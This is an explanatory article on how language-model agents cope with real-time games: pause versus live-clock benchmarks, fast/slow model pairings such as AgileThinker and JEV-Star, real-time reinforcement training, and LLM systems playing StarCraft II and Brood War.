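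The 18-point gap between the slowest clock and the paused one is surprising, because at 64 times slower, a ten-second reply takes less than a fifth of a second of game time, which is quicker than most people can react. Aggarwal and Welleck suggest that some tasks stay difficult as long as anything moves at all. Even a small delay forces the model to predict where an object will be, which it never has to do when the game pauses on the frame it is looking at.

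The 9% does not measure the share of all real-time tasks that Astra can do. Aggarwal and Welleck instructed the AI agents building the games to make quick action necessary, and a second set of agents searched for shortcuts that would let a slow player succeed. The games are hard for people too. One author, playing them for the first time, passed 9 of 20, though with so few games the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to two thirds.

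Pausing is also informative only for models that can do the task at all. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, passed 1% of the games and only 2% of modified versions that didn't require quick action, so its slowness explains very little of its failure.

With a running clock, a model's response time depends on both how much it writes and how fast its provider's hardware is. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with a third clock, which advances the world by one second for every 64 tokens the model generates, so a 640-token reply advances it by ten seconds on any hardware. The tests used 50 tasks, 30 on imitation websites (such as winning an auction or buying a ticket before it sells out) and 20 in games.

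Claude Opus 5 at high effort completed 70% of the tasks with the world paused, 30% on the token clock and 14% in actual time. The drop from 70% to 30% comes from the length of its replies. The further drop to 14% presumably comes from delays the token clock leaves out, such as the time to read each screenshot, and from the model generating somewhat fewer than 64 tokens a second.

More reasoning helped all six models that Tang and colleagues compared in the paused condition, but the results were mixed once time counted. On the token clock, high effort cut Opus 5's success rate from 44% to 30% but raised that of Kimi-K3, a Chinese open model, from 24% to 36%. In actual time, it cut GPT-5.6 Sol's from 16% to 8%. These are differences of four to seven tasks out of 50, so none is very reliable on its own. Still, choosing high effort for every model based on the paused results would probably sometimes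 be a mistake.

The best live success rate in *Realtime-Bench* was 44%, far above the 9% in *Gym-Anything-RT*, partly because *Realtime-Bench* includes websites where a delay of several seconds is often acceptable. GPT-6 Astra completed 52% of the web tasks, compared with only 7% for people, who had to work out unfamiliar rules under time pressure. In the games, people succeeded 72% of the time and the best agent 32%. People acted every 0.87 seconds on average, compared with every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds for the agents.

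Speed alone doesn't guarantee a high score. Pan and colleagues tested ten decision models, including Jev. All ten answered in under a second on average, but their scores ranged from 1.65 to 16.62 out of 100. StartLux 27B scored highest, although it was the second slowest of the ten at 0.82 seconds. MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed, a language model that its maker promotes for its speed, took 1.6 seconds and scored 5.95. Among models fast enough to take part, the quality of the decisions seems to matter more than saving another few tenths of a second.

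### Reacting, planning, or both at once

Quick answers may be shallow and careful ones late, so Wen and colleagues tested running a quick model and a careful one side by side in Real-Time Reasoning Gym, which they released in November 2025. It contains three games, each lasting at most 100 steps. In Freeway, the agent crosses eight lanes of traffic and goes back to the start if a car hits it. In Snake, it eats apples that disappear after a while. In Overcooked, it prepares soup with a scripted partner that switches unpredictably between two routines. The agents receive the state as text, including the exact position and speed of every car, so the test does not involve vision or hidden information.

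Three kinds of agent played these games:

- The reactive agent used DeepSeek-V3, which answers without a long chain of reasoning, and chose one action per step.
- The planning agent used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. It reasoned for as many steps as it needed, while the game applied default actions, and then produced a sequence of moves.
- AgileThinker ran both models at once. R1 reasoned without interruption about a snapshot of the game. Near the end of each step, V3 received the latest observation together with whatever R1 had written so far, and chose the action.

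In the third design, unlike in most earlier pairs of fast and slow models, the fast model reads unfinished reasoning. R1 is working from an outdated snapshot by then, but much of what it has worked out, such as that the nearest apple lies in a dead end, remains true for many steps.

Wen and colleagues varied the difficulty by adding obstacles or lengthening the route, and kept the game advancing once every 8,000 tokens. From the easy level to the hard one, the reactive agent's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.89 to 0.15, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

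They varied the time pressure by changing the number of tokens per step, and kept the difficulty at medium. The table gives the average scores over the three games and converts the tokens into time at 21 tokens a second, the speed Wen and colleagues measured, and at 100 tokens a second.

| Tokens per step | Time at 21 tokens/s | Time at 100 tokens/s | Reactive | Planning | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
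| 32,000 | 25 min | 5 min 20 s | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 16,000 | 13 min | 2 min 40 s | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 6 min | 1 min 20 s | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 3 min | 40 s | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

AgileThinker is most useful when the game is not easy and the time per step is moderate. On easy levels the reactive agent alone does just as well, and with 32,000 tokens per step the planning agent does slightly better than AgileThinker. The advantage can also disappear when time is very short. Wen and colleagues repeated the experiment on the hard level with a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2. At 4,000 tokens per step, AgileThinker averaged 0.39 over the three games and the reactive agent averaged 0.42.

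AgileThinker uses twice the computation of a single agent, which could explain its higher scores. To check this, Wen and colleagues made its two models take turns, so that together they generated no more tokens than a single agent. The score fell from 0.84 to 0.72 in Freeway and from 0.92 to 0.85 in Overcooked, and rose slightly in Snake. All three scores were still well above those of either agent alone, so most of the advantage comes from the division of labor between the two models.

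These time limits are very lenient. At 100 tokens a second, even the strictest gives the agent 40 seconds per move, and StarCraft II runs almost 900 game loops in that time. The fast half of AgileThinker is also slow by the standards of a strategy game. It did best with about 2,000 tokens per step in Snake and Overcooked and 5,000 in Freeway, which take about 20 and 50 seconds at the same speed.

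In a test on a real clock, with six minutes per step and ten hours per full game, the planning agent scored 0.12 in Freeway, 0.04 in Snake and 0.00 in Overcooked. The absolute scores are out of date, because V3 and R1 were about a year old when the paper came out and newer models are far more capable, but the 2026 benchmarks show the same trade-off.

### Training a model to answer in time

AgileThinker leaves the models unchanged and sets a time limit for each in advance. Schneider and colleagues instead let the model, Qwen3-4B, decide how long to take in their experiments with Snake and Frogger (which is much like Freeway), published in November 2026. Their intervals ranged from 400 tokens down to 50. At 100 tokens a second, that is 4 seconds down to half a second, so the hardest setting is close to what a strategy game requires.

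The training used reinforcement learning with three additions. The first was to collect the practice games in the real-time loop, so reasoning for too long made the model lose games.

The second deals with stale state. Normally a model receives no new observations until it has acted. Here the program inserted each new observation into the model's text while the model was still reasoning. A model halfway through planning a step forward can then change the plan if a car has moved into the lane.

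The third was to raise the time pressure gradually. With $N$ training steps in total and a change every $\kappa$ steps, the interval at step $n$ is

$$\Delta^{n} = \Delta^{\text{start}} \cdot \rho^{\lfloor n/\kappa \rfloor}, \qquad \rho = \left(\frac{\Delta^{\text{end}}}{\Delta^{\text{start}}}\right)^{\kappa/N}$$

Training lasted 640 steps. The token budget started at 1,600 and changed every 40 steps. For it to end at 50, $\rho$ has to be about 0.81, so each change cut the model's time by roughly a fifth.

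Schneider and colleagues added the techniques one at a time in Snake. The baseline is the same model trained in a game that waits for each action. A score of 1 means the agent collected everything.

| Training | 200 tokens | 100 tokens | 50 tokens | New task, 200 | New task, 100 | New task, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game that waits | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| + real-time practice games | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
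| + observations during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| + rising time pressure | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Practicing in real time helped the most, adding 48 points on average, although the first technique applied has the most room to improve scores. Fresh observations helped a lot at 200 tokens but much less at 100 or 50, perhaps because a model with so little time can't make much use of new information. The gradual schedule made up most of that shortfall on the tasks the model had trained on. On the new task at 50 tokens, fresh observations and the gradual schedule together added only 8 points.

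Across both games, cutting the interval from 400 tokens to 50 cost each method the following share of its reward:

| Method | Loss on trained tasks | Loss on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| All three techniques | 18% | 31% |
| Training with a fixed token limit | 43% | 54% |
| AgileThinker | 60% | 52% |
| Training in a game that waits | at least 97% | at least 97% |

AgileThinker averaged only 18% of the possible reward on the new tasks, and its losses look moderate mainly because it had less reward to lose. At 400 tokens, a fixed limit worked as well as the full method, so the extra techniques help only when time is very short. Schneider and colleagues also trained a model to output only an action. Even at the shortest intervals, the models trained to reason in real time matched or beat it, so a few dozen tokens of reasoning can be worth the delay.

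Some findings from two small games also apply to larger ones. Every row of the Snake experiment used the same model and games, so the training must have caused the difference between rows. A model that writes out its reasoning is therefore probably not bound to fail under time pressure. The result is consistent with OpenAI Five, which also trained with its own delay.

Snake, however, lacks much of what makes a strategy game difficult. The agent sees all 80 squares of the board and moves a single character, and the effect of a bad move usually appears within a few steps.

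Fresh observations would also take longer to read in StarCraft, because a report on two armies could be long, while a small board takes little text to describe. A clock that counts only generated tokens leaves out this reading time. The "new task" was a new goal in a familiar game, such as collecting numbered items in order, so the experiment doesn't show whether timing learned in Snake would carry over to a different game. The gradual schedule also requires control over the speed of the world, which is possible only in a simulator.

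### Telling the failures apart

When an agent loses a live game, the score doesn't show whether the agent was slow or wrong, and the remedies differ. A useful log records when the model received each observation, when it replied, when the action took effect, how many tokens it generated, and the game state at the start and end of that period. This information is usually enough to distinguish four failures.

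**Late action** means that the reply arrives after the game is lost or the opportunity has gone. The log shows default actions at the decisive moment. Tang and colleagues observed this in the board game Gomoku, where Gemini 3.8 Flash noted that it had ten seconds to move, kept rechecking coordinates for 1,501 tokens, and answered after 12.5 seconds. The clearest case is the model that Schneider and colleagues trained in a game that pauses for each reply, which lost every game of Frogger at 50 tokens through inaction.

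**Stale state.** The action takes effect, but it suits an earlier situation. The observation was stale if the recorded states show that the action was safe in the state the model observed but harmful in the state where it took effect. In one of Wen and colleagues' Snake games, the planning agent worked out a good route from the first step but did not account for the snake's movement in the meantime, and steered it into a wall.

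A model can also hold an outdated belief for reasons other than delay. On an imitation cruise-booking site, GPT-5.6 Sol closed the bookings for two cancelled departures, and an update then reopened one of them. The model received the updated screen six seconds later, but it waited and then moved on without using the new information. A faster model of the same kind would probably have made the same mistake.

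**Truncated reasoning.** A harness can prevent late replies by cutting the model off at a token limit. The token count of a truncated reply is then at the limit, and the answer is missing or arbitrary. When Wen and colleagues cut R1 off this way, its average score was 0.01, compared with 0.39 for V3, which doesn't reason at length. R1 made sensible moves mainly when its reasoning happened to finish within the limit. Asking a model to keep to a budget is also unreliable, and Gemini 2.5 Flash often exceeded its budget. To confirm that truncation is the problem, one can let the same reply run to its end and see whether the action changes.

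Training with a fixed limit makes truncation less damaging but doesn't remove it. In Frogger at 50 tokens, the model that Schneider and colleagues trained this way never lost through inaction but lost 76% of its games through bad moves. The model with all three techniques lost 19% through inaction and 12% through bad moves, and won the rest.

A **shallow choice** is a reply that is complete, on time and based on the current state, but is still a poor move. In Snake, for example, DeepSeek-V3 went for the nearest apple and was trapped three steps later. Pausing the game doesn't help by itself, but pausing it and allowing more reasoning often does. This failure shows up in results as a score that stays the same as time pressure rises but drops as the task gets harder, as the reactive agent's does.

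Fast models are especially prone to misjudging whether to act or wait. Tang and colleagues looked at three models with no adjustable reasoning effort, including Jev. This error caused 26% of these models' failures, about twice the share for other models at low effort. Reasoning for too long caused only 0.7%.

Tang and colleagues also had an AI judge assign a main cause to each of 2,326 failed live attempts. It attributed 41% to timing in a broad sense: reasoning for too long, misjudging when to act, or losing track of changes. That seems low next to Astra's jump from 9% to 75% when the games paused, but the tasks differ, and many failures have more than one cause. The judge also attributed 21% of the failures to incomplete attempts and 16% to errors in operating the interface, and some of the incomplete attempts may themselves result from the model being slow. Rerunning the same tasks with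 the clock stopped gives better evidence of how much delay hurts performance than a judge's reading of the log.

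## Choosing which decisions the language model makes

A model that needs several seconds to answer can still play a fast game if it has few decisions to make. Most designers of StarCraft II systems therefore have the model choose higher-level actions, so that each reply covers more of the game, and hand-written code fills in the rest. Some of the skill then comes from the code, so a win is weaker evidence of the model's own ability.

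### One attack at four levels

Just before the attack at 7:33 in JEV-Star's game against the level 7 AI, GPT-6 Astra's latest plan switched the army to attack. Jev then gave one "attack" command, which game code turned into 24 orders to units. A designer could have a language model produce the plan, the command, the unit orders, or something in between.

| Level | The attack as a model would write it | Left to code or a faster model | Decisions per minute |
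|---|---|---|---|
| Single orders | "Stalker 434, attack building 249", and so on for all 24 units | Carrying out each order | About 4,000, for the army alone |
| Group orders | "Stalkers at base A2, attack base B1" | Each unit's path and target | About 36, for the army alone |
| Macro commands | "Attack" | Also which units go, and where | Up to 60, for army and economy together |
| Strategic plan | "Attack with at least 44 supply of army, keep going for 30 seconds, retreat below 26" | Also every purchase and the timing of every command | About 1, for the whole game |

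Supply is the game's measure of army size. The first figure assumes each unit gets a new order every eight game loops, the rate Ma and colleagues used in separate small battles. The second assumes three groups that each get a new order every five seconds. The last two are based on JEV-Star's full games.

A model that writes 50 tokens a second, with ten tokens per order, would need almost five seconds to write the 24 orders once, and more than 100 game loops would pass in that time. A language model therefore cannot issue individual orders in a live battle of this size unless many copies of it write at once.

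Each step down the table also removes options. With single orders, a model can pull back one wounded soldier or have six others fire at the same target. With group orders, it can still attack from two sides. With a bare "attack", it can do none of these unless the programmer wrote code for it. The code then determines how well the army fights, so the army still shoots at sensible targets when the model's plan is poor but shoots no better when the plan is excellent.

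In *LLM-PySC2*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2024) tested how the same model performs when it has to control the game in more detail. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played full games under three sets of controls, with 12 games at each difficulty. With coarse army control, the model ordered the whole army to attack, defend or retreat. With fine army control, it moved individual groups and used their special abilities. Coarse building control only required the model to name a building, while fine building control also required coordinates.

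| Army control | Building control | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Coarse | 100% | 100% | 92% | 50% | 42% | 8% | 0% |
| Fine | Coarse | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Coarse | Fine | 75% | 17% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The drop at level 3 happened because the model gave bad orders. It placed buildings in dangerous or impossible spots, and in separate small battles it left long-range units standing still while short-range enemies hit them. Slowness doesn't explain the drop, because the program waited for all the replies, up to a time limit, before it executed any orders.

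The comparison is partly confounded because finer control also required more copies of the model, which had to send one another messages. Li and colleagues found that the copies tended to believe whatever their teammates wrote, so some of the losses are probably due to poor communication. GPT-4o-mini is also far weaker than the models of late 2026, so its zeros don't show what those models can do. Still, the drop is large enough to cast doubt on any comparison between systems that used different levels of control.

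### The first systems, 2023 and 2024

*Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (Ma, Mi and colleagues, 2023) introduced TextStarCraft II, an interface that describes the game to a model in words and accepts written commands. The model makes macro decisions, such as which unit to train or which upgrade to research. Scripts place the buildings and pick the targets.

To reduce the number of calls to the model, they used a method called chain of summarization. A rule-based program shortens each observation $o_i$ to its essentials, $\hat{o}_i$. After $K$ observations the system combines them into one summary $\sigma$, the model reasons about it step by step, and a program extracts $K$ commands from the reply:

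$$\sigma = S_{\text{MF}}(\hat{o}_1, \ldots, \hat{o}_K), \qquad (a_1, \ldots, a_K) = \text{Ex}(\text{CoT}(\sigma))$$

Here $S_{\text{MF}}$ is the summary over several observations, $\text{CoT}$ is the model's written reasoning and $\text{Ex}$ is the extraction. The commands go into a queue and the game executes one per step, so one call covers $K$ steps. The model sees how the situation has been developing as well as its latest state. The drawback is that the last command in the queue is based on a game state that is $K$ steps old.

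With this method, GPT-4-Turbo won 12 of 20 games against the level 5 AI, which is compatible with a true win rate from 39% to 78%. GPT-3.5 won 11 games, Gemini Pro won 5 and Claude 2.1 won 3. The prompt mattered more than the choice between the two OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 won no games at level 5 with a simple prompt, but it won half with a prompt that asked it for an overview, an analysis, a plan and a guess at the opponent's strategy.

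Ma and colleagues also tested a much smaller model, Qwen 1.8B, against people in real time. They had trained it on records of GPT-3.5's games and removed the written reasoning, so it ran quickly on a home computer. It won 5 of 10 games against a Gold-level player rated 2,556 and lost all 20 against a Grandmaster and a professional. It isn't a general language model in the sense used here, because it was trained on the game, but it is an early example of giving up reasoning for speed.

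*SwarmBrain* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which plays the swarming alien race Zerg, divides the work differently. One call to GPT-3.5 writes a strategy, and another translates it into group orders such as "Zerglings at A1, attack B1". The researchers first tried ordering each Zergling separately, but the model controlled them poorly, and separate orders seemed unnecessary in large attacks.

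The model was too slow to handle emergencies, so Shao and colleagues gave each type of unit a state machine, a small program that switches between fixed behaviors. A worker normally gathers minerals. If a few enemy soldiers attack, it fights back along with just enough of its neighbors. If the enemies are too strong, it flees. Other rules determine which enemies the combat units kill first and when they attack from several sides.

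SwarmBrain won 23 of 30 games at level 5. At least three of the seven losses came from scripts that failed to carry out the model's commands correctly, and another two came from bad strategic decisions, such as building an extra base that ruined the economy. The prewritten combat rules must have contributed to the wins, but Shao and colleagues did not report results for the rules without the model.

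### Later systems, 2025 and 2026

Systems since then have mostly kept the macro commands and improved how the model arrives at them. By 2025, several had beaten level 7.

In *Hierarchical Expert Prompt for Large-Language-Model*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) put human knowledge of the game into the prompt. They described two standard Protoss strategies, with the key buildings, timing and suitable situations for each, and told the model to meet urgent economic needs first. With this prompt, GPT-3.5 won 9 of 12 games at level 6 and 3 of 12 at level 7. The earlier method had won none of 12 at level 6. The model's weights were unchanged, so the gain came from the human knowledge in the prompt. Each call to the model took nearly 14 seconds, or about 300 game loops at normal speed, and the game paused until the reply arrived.

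*Memory-Augmented State Machine Prompting* (Qi, Ni and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt that describes a state machine in plain words, with states such as "defensive" and "aggressive" and conditions for moving between them. A program stores the tactic that the model names and shows it to the model again at the next decision. With these additions and the coarse controls of *LLM-PySC2*, DeepSeek-V3 won 60% of its games at level 7, while no games were won through the interface without the additions. The memory seems to prevent a common failure in which the model decides afresh each time and keeps buying the cheapest units. At seven minutes, advanced units made up 40% of the army with the memory and 20% without it.

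In *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning*, Wu and Hu (2026) describe EpicStar, a system that copies moves from five recorded games won by a scripted player. EpicStar finds the recorded moment most similar to the current one and repeats the move made there. When the record has no move, the language model adds its own. With GPT-4o-mini, EpicStar won 27 of 40 games at level 5 and 12 of 40 at level 6.

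When Wu and Hu switched off the model's own moves, EpicStar still won 24 of 40 games at level 5, the same 60% that GPT-4-Turbo had reached in TextStarCraft II, but it won only 7 at level 6. So a system can win most of its games at level 5 with almost no contribution from the language model. The model seems to help more against the stronger opponent, although with 40 games the difference between 12 wins and 7 could be luck.

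Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SC2Arena and StarEvolve*, went back to low-level orders, which name individual units and exact positions. In StarEvolve, a planner writes commands in ordinary language, an executor turns them into orders, and verifiers send back anything that breaks a rule. With an untrained 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, in every role, Shen and colleagues removed the parts in turn and played 60 games against level 7 each time:

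| Planner | Verifiers | Wins out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1 |
| Yes | No | 22 |
| No | Yes | 24 |
| Yes | Yes | 33 |

After training on well-played winning games, the same model won 44 of 60. This is good evidence that language models can handle at least some low-level orders. GPT-4o-mini failed under fine control partly because it didn't check its orders before sending them. But the verifiers also add human knowledge. Their rules cover when to add supply and build more production, and one prompt includes a warning that the enemy will attack fiercely at 3:00. A rule like that is much better suited to a scripted opponent than a human one.

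StarWM-Agent, a system by Zhang and colleagues, adds a forecast to the decision process. The language model proposes an action, the trained prediction model described earlier estimates the situation five seconds later, and the language model then confirms or revises its choice. In one example, it first proposed a supply building, but trained a worker instead after the forecast showed that the building would leave it with only 50 minerals and plenty of supply it didn't need. With Qwen3-32B making the decisions, wins at level 7 rose from 4 to 10 out of 20 games.

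To find the source of the gain, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with the smaller Qwen3-8B. Without help, it won none of 20 games and spent 59% of its time unable to build units for lack of supply. When it could reconsider its choice without a forecast, this fell to 9%, but it won only one game. It won four with the trained forecast, and seven with chain of summarization added.

These additions would be hard to use in a live game. With the forecast, which looks five seconds ahead, the smaller model needed 11.6 seconds per decision, compared with 2 seconds without it. If the game had kept running, the predicted moment would have passed before the decision arrived. Zhang and colleagues suggest saving time by predicting only what changes or by using a smaller prediction model.

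*Adaptive Command* gives the model the fewest decisions. A behavior tree, a hierarchy of prewritten rules, plays the game. The model adjusts the tree only when the human player asks for something, such as an army of aircraft. Players can make these requests by voice. Ma and colleagues had 12 people each play six games against level 6, three with the system's help and three without, and they report that it helped beginners most. They also acknowledge that the behavior tree limits how well the system can play. Wins are weak evidence about autonomous control because the person, the model and the behavior tree all contribute to them.

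Some researchers call difficulty levels 5 to 7 "Hard", "Harder" and "VeryHard", while others call them "Harder", "VeryHard" and "Elite", so results with the same label may not be comparable. Shen and colleagues seem to have confused the two sets of names. They list TextStarCraft II's 50% and 8% beside StarEvolve's results at levels 6 and 7, but TextStarCraft II achieved those rates at levels 5 and 6. The error probably makes StarEvolve's lead look smaller than it was.

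| System | What the language model decides | Result at the highest non-cheating level reported |
|---|---|---|
| TextStarCraft II, 2023 | Macro commands | Level 6: 8% with GPT-3.5 |
| SwarmBrain, January 2024 | Strategy and group orders | Level 5: 23 of 30 |
| LLM-PySC2, coarse controls, November 2024 | Macro commands | Level 7: 0 of 12 |
| Hierarchical Expert Prompt, February 2025 | Macro commands, with strategies written by people | Level 7: 3 of 12 |
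| StarEvolve, 2025 | Orders to individual units, with checks | Level 7: 33 of 60, or 44 of 60 after training |
| State machine prompt, October 2025 | Macro commands within written rules | Level 7: 60% |
| EpicStar, 2026 | Additions to moves copied from a script | Level 6: 12 of 40 |
| StarWM-Agent, 2026 | Commands revised after a forecast | Level 7: 10 of 20 |
| JEV-Star, September 2026 | Plans, and choices from a menu | Level 7: 2 of 2 |

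The maps, races and models differ from row to row, so readers can't use the table to rank the systems. It does show that JEV-Star was not the first language-model system to beat level 7. Unlike most of the others, JEV-Star let the game keep running while its models worked.

### JEV-Star's full games

JEV-Star keeps the macro commands but splits the decisions between two models according to speed. With $x_t$ for the structured summary of the game at time $t$, the system works like this:

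$$a_t = \text{Jev}(M_t, x_t, p), \qquad p = \text{Astra}(p_{\text{old}}, x_s)$$

Jev chooses action $a_t$ from the menu $M_t$, using the current summary and the current plan $p$. GPT-6 Astra wrote that plan from the previous plan, $p_{\text{old}}$, and the summary at an earlier time $s$.

Before each choice, code builds a menu from a catalog of 73 commands by removing those that are currently impossible, for example because the player lacks the minerals or has no free building to train the unit. Jev returns the identifier of one command from the menu, which may be "wait". Code checks the choice, carries it out and includes the outcome in the next summary. In the four games the system won, Jev made about 54 choices a minute and chose to wait 68% of the time, so it gave about 17 commands other than "wait" a minute.

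GPT-6 Astra's plan sets targets for workers and bases, priorities for production, and an attacking or defensive posture for the army. The model took a median of 27.6 seconds to return a plan, and the old plan stayed in force until then. A new plan is therefore typically about half a minute out of date when it takes effect. That delay would make an order to dodge useless, but it matters little for a decision to build a second base.

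Code also enforces the plan. If the plan calls for saving up for a base, code removes less important purchases from the options until there is enough money, with exceptions for emergencies. It also makes the army keep its posture. The attack at 7:33 had to last at least 30 seconds, and the army would retreat only if it shrank well below the size required to attack, so small losses couldn't make it turn around.

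The first expansion in the same game shows how the parts work together. At 1:34, GPT-6 Astra's plan called for a second base at around 19 workers. Code then held back other spending. At 2:56 the player had the 400 minerals needed for a base, "build Nexus" (the Protoss main building) appeared on the menu, and Jev chose it in 0.39 seconds. The building was under construction by 3:05. The player had 22 workers by then, so the plan guided the timing only roughly.

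Jev alone never got this far. In its one full game, against level 2, it grew to 68 workers but stayed on a single base until the 20-minute time limit ended the game. It spent minerals on whatever it could afford, so it never had more than 335 at any decision. Since the menu listed only affordable commands, a second base never appeared on it. Jev also ordered six attacks and seven retreats, reversing five of the attacks within two seconds.

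| Opponent | Controller | Result | Game time | Estimated model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | Jev alone | Time limit | 20:00 | $0.11 |
| Level 5 | Jev and GPT-6 Astra | Win | 13:28 | $4.52 |
| Level 6 | Jev and GPT-6 Astra | Win | 10:49 | $3.01 |
| Level 7 | Jev and GPT-6 Astra | Win | 12:48 | $2.83 |
| Level 7 | Jev and GPT-6 Astra | Win | 15:55 | $4.48 |
| Level 8 | Jev and GPT-6 Astra | Loss | 10:14 | $3.01 |

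The four wins cost an average of $3.71 each, and GPT-6 Astra accounts for 96% of that even though it made only about one decision a minute. Jev's median response time in these games was 0.422 seconds, or between nine and ten game loops, and 95% of its responses took at most 0.531 seconds. OpenAI Five reacted in about half Jev's median time. Jev's larger disadvantage is that it could act only once per second, while OpenAI Five made 7.5 decisions per second.

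At level 8, the built-in AI can see through the fog of war. JEV-Star lost its game at this level without ever attacking. At five minutes, its army was worth 900 resources, compared with 1,525 for the opponent's. One game isn't enough to tell whether the extra vision decided the result or whether JEV-Star would also lose some games like this at level 7.

### How much the level 7 wins prove

Two wins are very few. The Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate a true rate from a small sample, has a simple lower limit for a player that wins all of its $n$ games:

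$$\text{lower limit} = \frac{n}{n + z^2}, \qquad z = 1.96 \text{ for 95\% confidence}$$

For $n = 2$ this gives 34%, so a system that loses almost two thirds of its games against level 7 could plausibly have produced this record. Counting all four wins raises the limit to 51%, but two of them came against weaker opponents. All the games also used the same map, the same pairing of races and a custom start with eight workers.

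The comparison between Jev alone and Jev with GPT-6 Astra is also weak because the two controllers faced different opponents, and Ma and colleagues improved the menu descriptions and the code that carries out commands between the two tests. The available units also differed. Jev alone bought 17 Sentries, a support unit that the menu never offered in the combined games. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't isolate the effect of planning.

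The system may not need GPT-6 Astra at all. Jev's worst failure came from never saving up for a base, and code that reserves the money would have fixed it whether the decision to build came from a model or a fixed rule. A programmer could write "expand at 19 workers" once and keep it for every game. Ma and colleagues propose running the same code with the planner on and off. A third version, with a fixed plan written by a person, would show whether a model that revises the plan during the game does better than fixed instructions. Li and colleagues' success with written strategies for GPT-3.5 suggests that such instructions could help a lot.

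Level 7 is also a modest opponent by human standards, with a rating estimated earlier at about 2,600. A system that wins 34% of its games against level 7 would be rated about 2,370 on that scale, so two wins suggest that JEV-Star is at least about that good. They can't show how much better it might be, since a Grandmaster would also be expected to win both games.

Level 7's true rating may be higher than the estimated 2,600. Wu and Hu describe even level 6 as roughly above-average human play, and the small Qwen model, which played evenly against the player rated 2,556, won only 8 of 20 games against level 5. But the same model lost all ten games to a Grandmaster rated 5,001, and AlphaStar's weakest race reached 5,835. Even if the estimate is several hundred points too low, level 7 is still far below Grandmaster.

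JEV-Star shows that a system built from two general models, neither trained for StarCraft II, can keep an economy and an army going in a live game and beat an ordinary opponent at least some of the time. GPT-6 Astra alone could not have done this if it had to spend 27 seconds on every command, and Jev alone couldn't beat level 2. Dividing the work between them is probably necessary, but the code that connects them may contribute as much to the result as either model.

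### The same division in robots

Robot builders face a similar mismatch, because a robot has to correct its movements many times a second and a large model can't reason that fast. GR00T N1, a model for humanoid robots that NVIDIA described in a March 2025 paper of the same name, also has a slow part and a fast part. The slow part, a vision-language model, interprets the camera images and the instruction 10 times a second. The fast part turns the slow part's output into 120 motor commands a second.

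Both parts of GR00T N1 are much faster than their counterparts in JEV-Star. GR00T N1's slow part passes internal numerical features to its fast part, whereas GPT-6 Astra writes a plan that people can read and code can enforce. NVIDIA also trained the two parts together on robot data, so the fast part learned to use those features. Jev had no such training and had to work from the plan's wording and the menu.

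GR00T N1 is therefore closer to the system of Hösch and colleagues than to a pair of general models. In their system, a language model directs specialists trained with reinforcement learning. In both systems, the part that acts quickly was trained on the task.

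## Testing general models in live play

JEV-Star's planner could spend half a minute on each plan because a faster model kept playing in the meantime. In *Brood War Bench*, Swerdlow had language models play whole games of Brood War without a faster model to act while they reasoned. The game did not pause for them, and even the best played like beginners.

### Brood War Bench

The benchmark began as a version of Brood War that people could play only by instructing an AI agent. Swerdlow's friends did surprisingly well at it, although they had hardly played StarCraft. They told him they had just asked the agent to attack, and it had built a small army and carried out the whole attack. He then wanted to know how far the agents would get on their own.

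Each competitor was a model running inside a coding agent, a program that lets a model issue commands and work through a long task step by step. OpenAI's models ran in Codex and Anthropic's in Claude Code. The agents sent their orders to the game in batches. There were 171 games, and each of the top ten systems played 18, which is consistent with 19 systems each playing every other system once.

The table gives the results for the main systems. The last column gives the 95% Wilson interval, the measure of uncertainty also used for JEV-Star's wins.

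| Model and effort | Won–lost | Actions per minute | Cost per game | Plausible true win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, xhigh | 18–0 | 12.6 | $10.54 | 82–100% |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 16–2 | 17.2 | $15.11 | 67–97% |
| Claude Fable | 15–3 | 12.6 | $12.24 | 61–94% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 14–4 | 25.7 | $21.07 | 55–91% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 13–5 | 10.1 | $5.12 | 49–88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 12–6 | 18.1 | $9.23 | 44–84% |
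| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 11–7 | 8.0 | $3.23 | 39–80% |

Astra took 12.6 actions a minute, or one every 4.8 seconds on average. Its decisions must have been further apart than that, because one batch can contain several actions.

The settings that reason more cost less per game. They also act less often, and Astra's cost per game rises almost exactly in line with its actions per minute, probably because the agent has to reread the game state before each new batch of actions, which also costs money. Even the cheapest Astra setting cost almost three times as much per game as JEV-Star did in the games it won, although the two systems played different games against different opponents.

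The comparison between Astra and Fable is less controlled than the one between Astra's effort settings, because Codex and Claude Code are different harnesses. Some of the gap between the two companies' models may come from the harnesses.

### What beginner play looked like

Older models tended to play Brood War as if it were turn-based, and the opponent destroyed them while they were still reasoning about what to do. Newer models sometimes made the same mistake, but Swerdlow found that they took much more account of the time they spent reasoning.

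This slowness affected which tactics won. In Protoss games, OpenAI's models often sent a Probe, a worker unit, across the map to attack the enemy's workers or buildings. A single worker does little damage, but the opposing agents often spent dozens of seconds deciding how to respond and did nothing else. A quick opponent would have dealt with the worker, so some of the wins came from a tactic that works mainly against other slow models.

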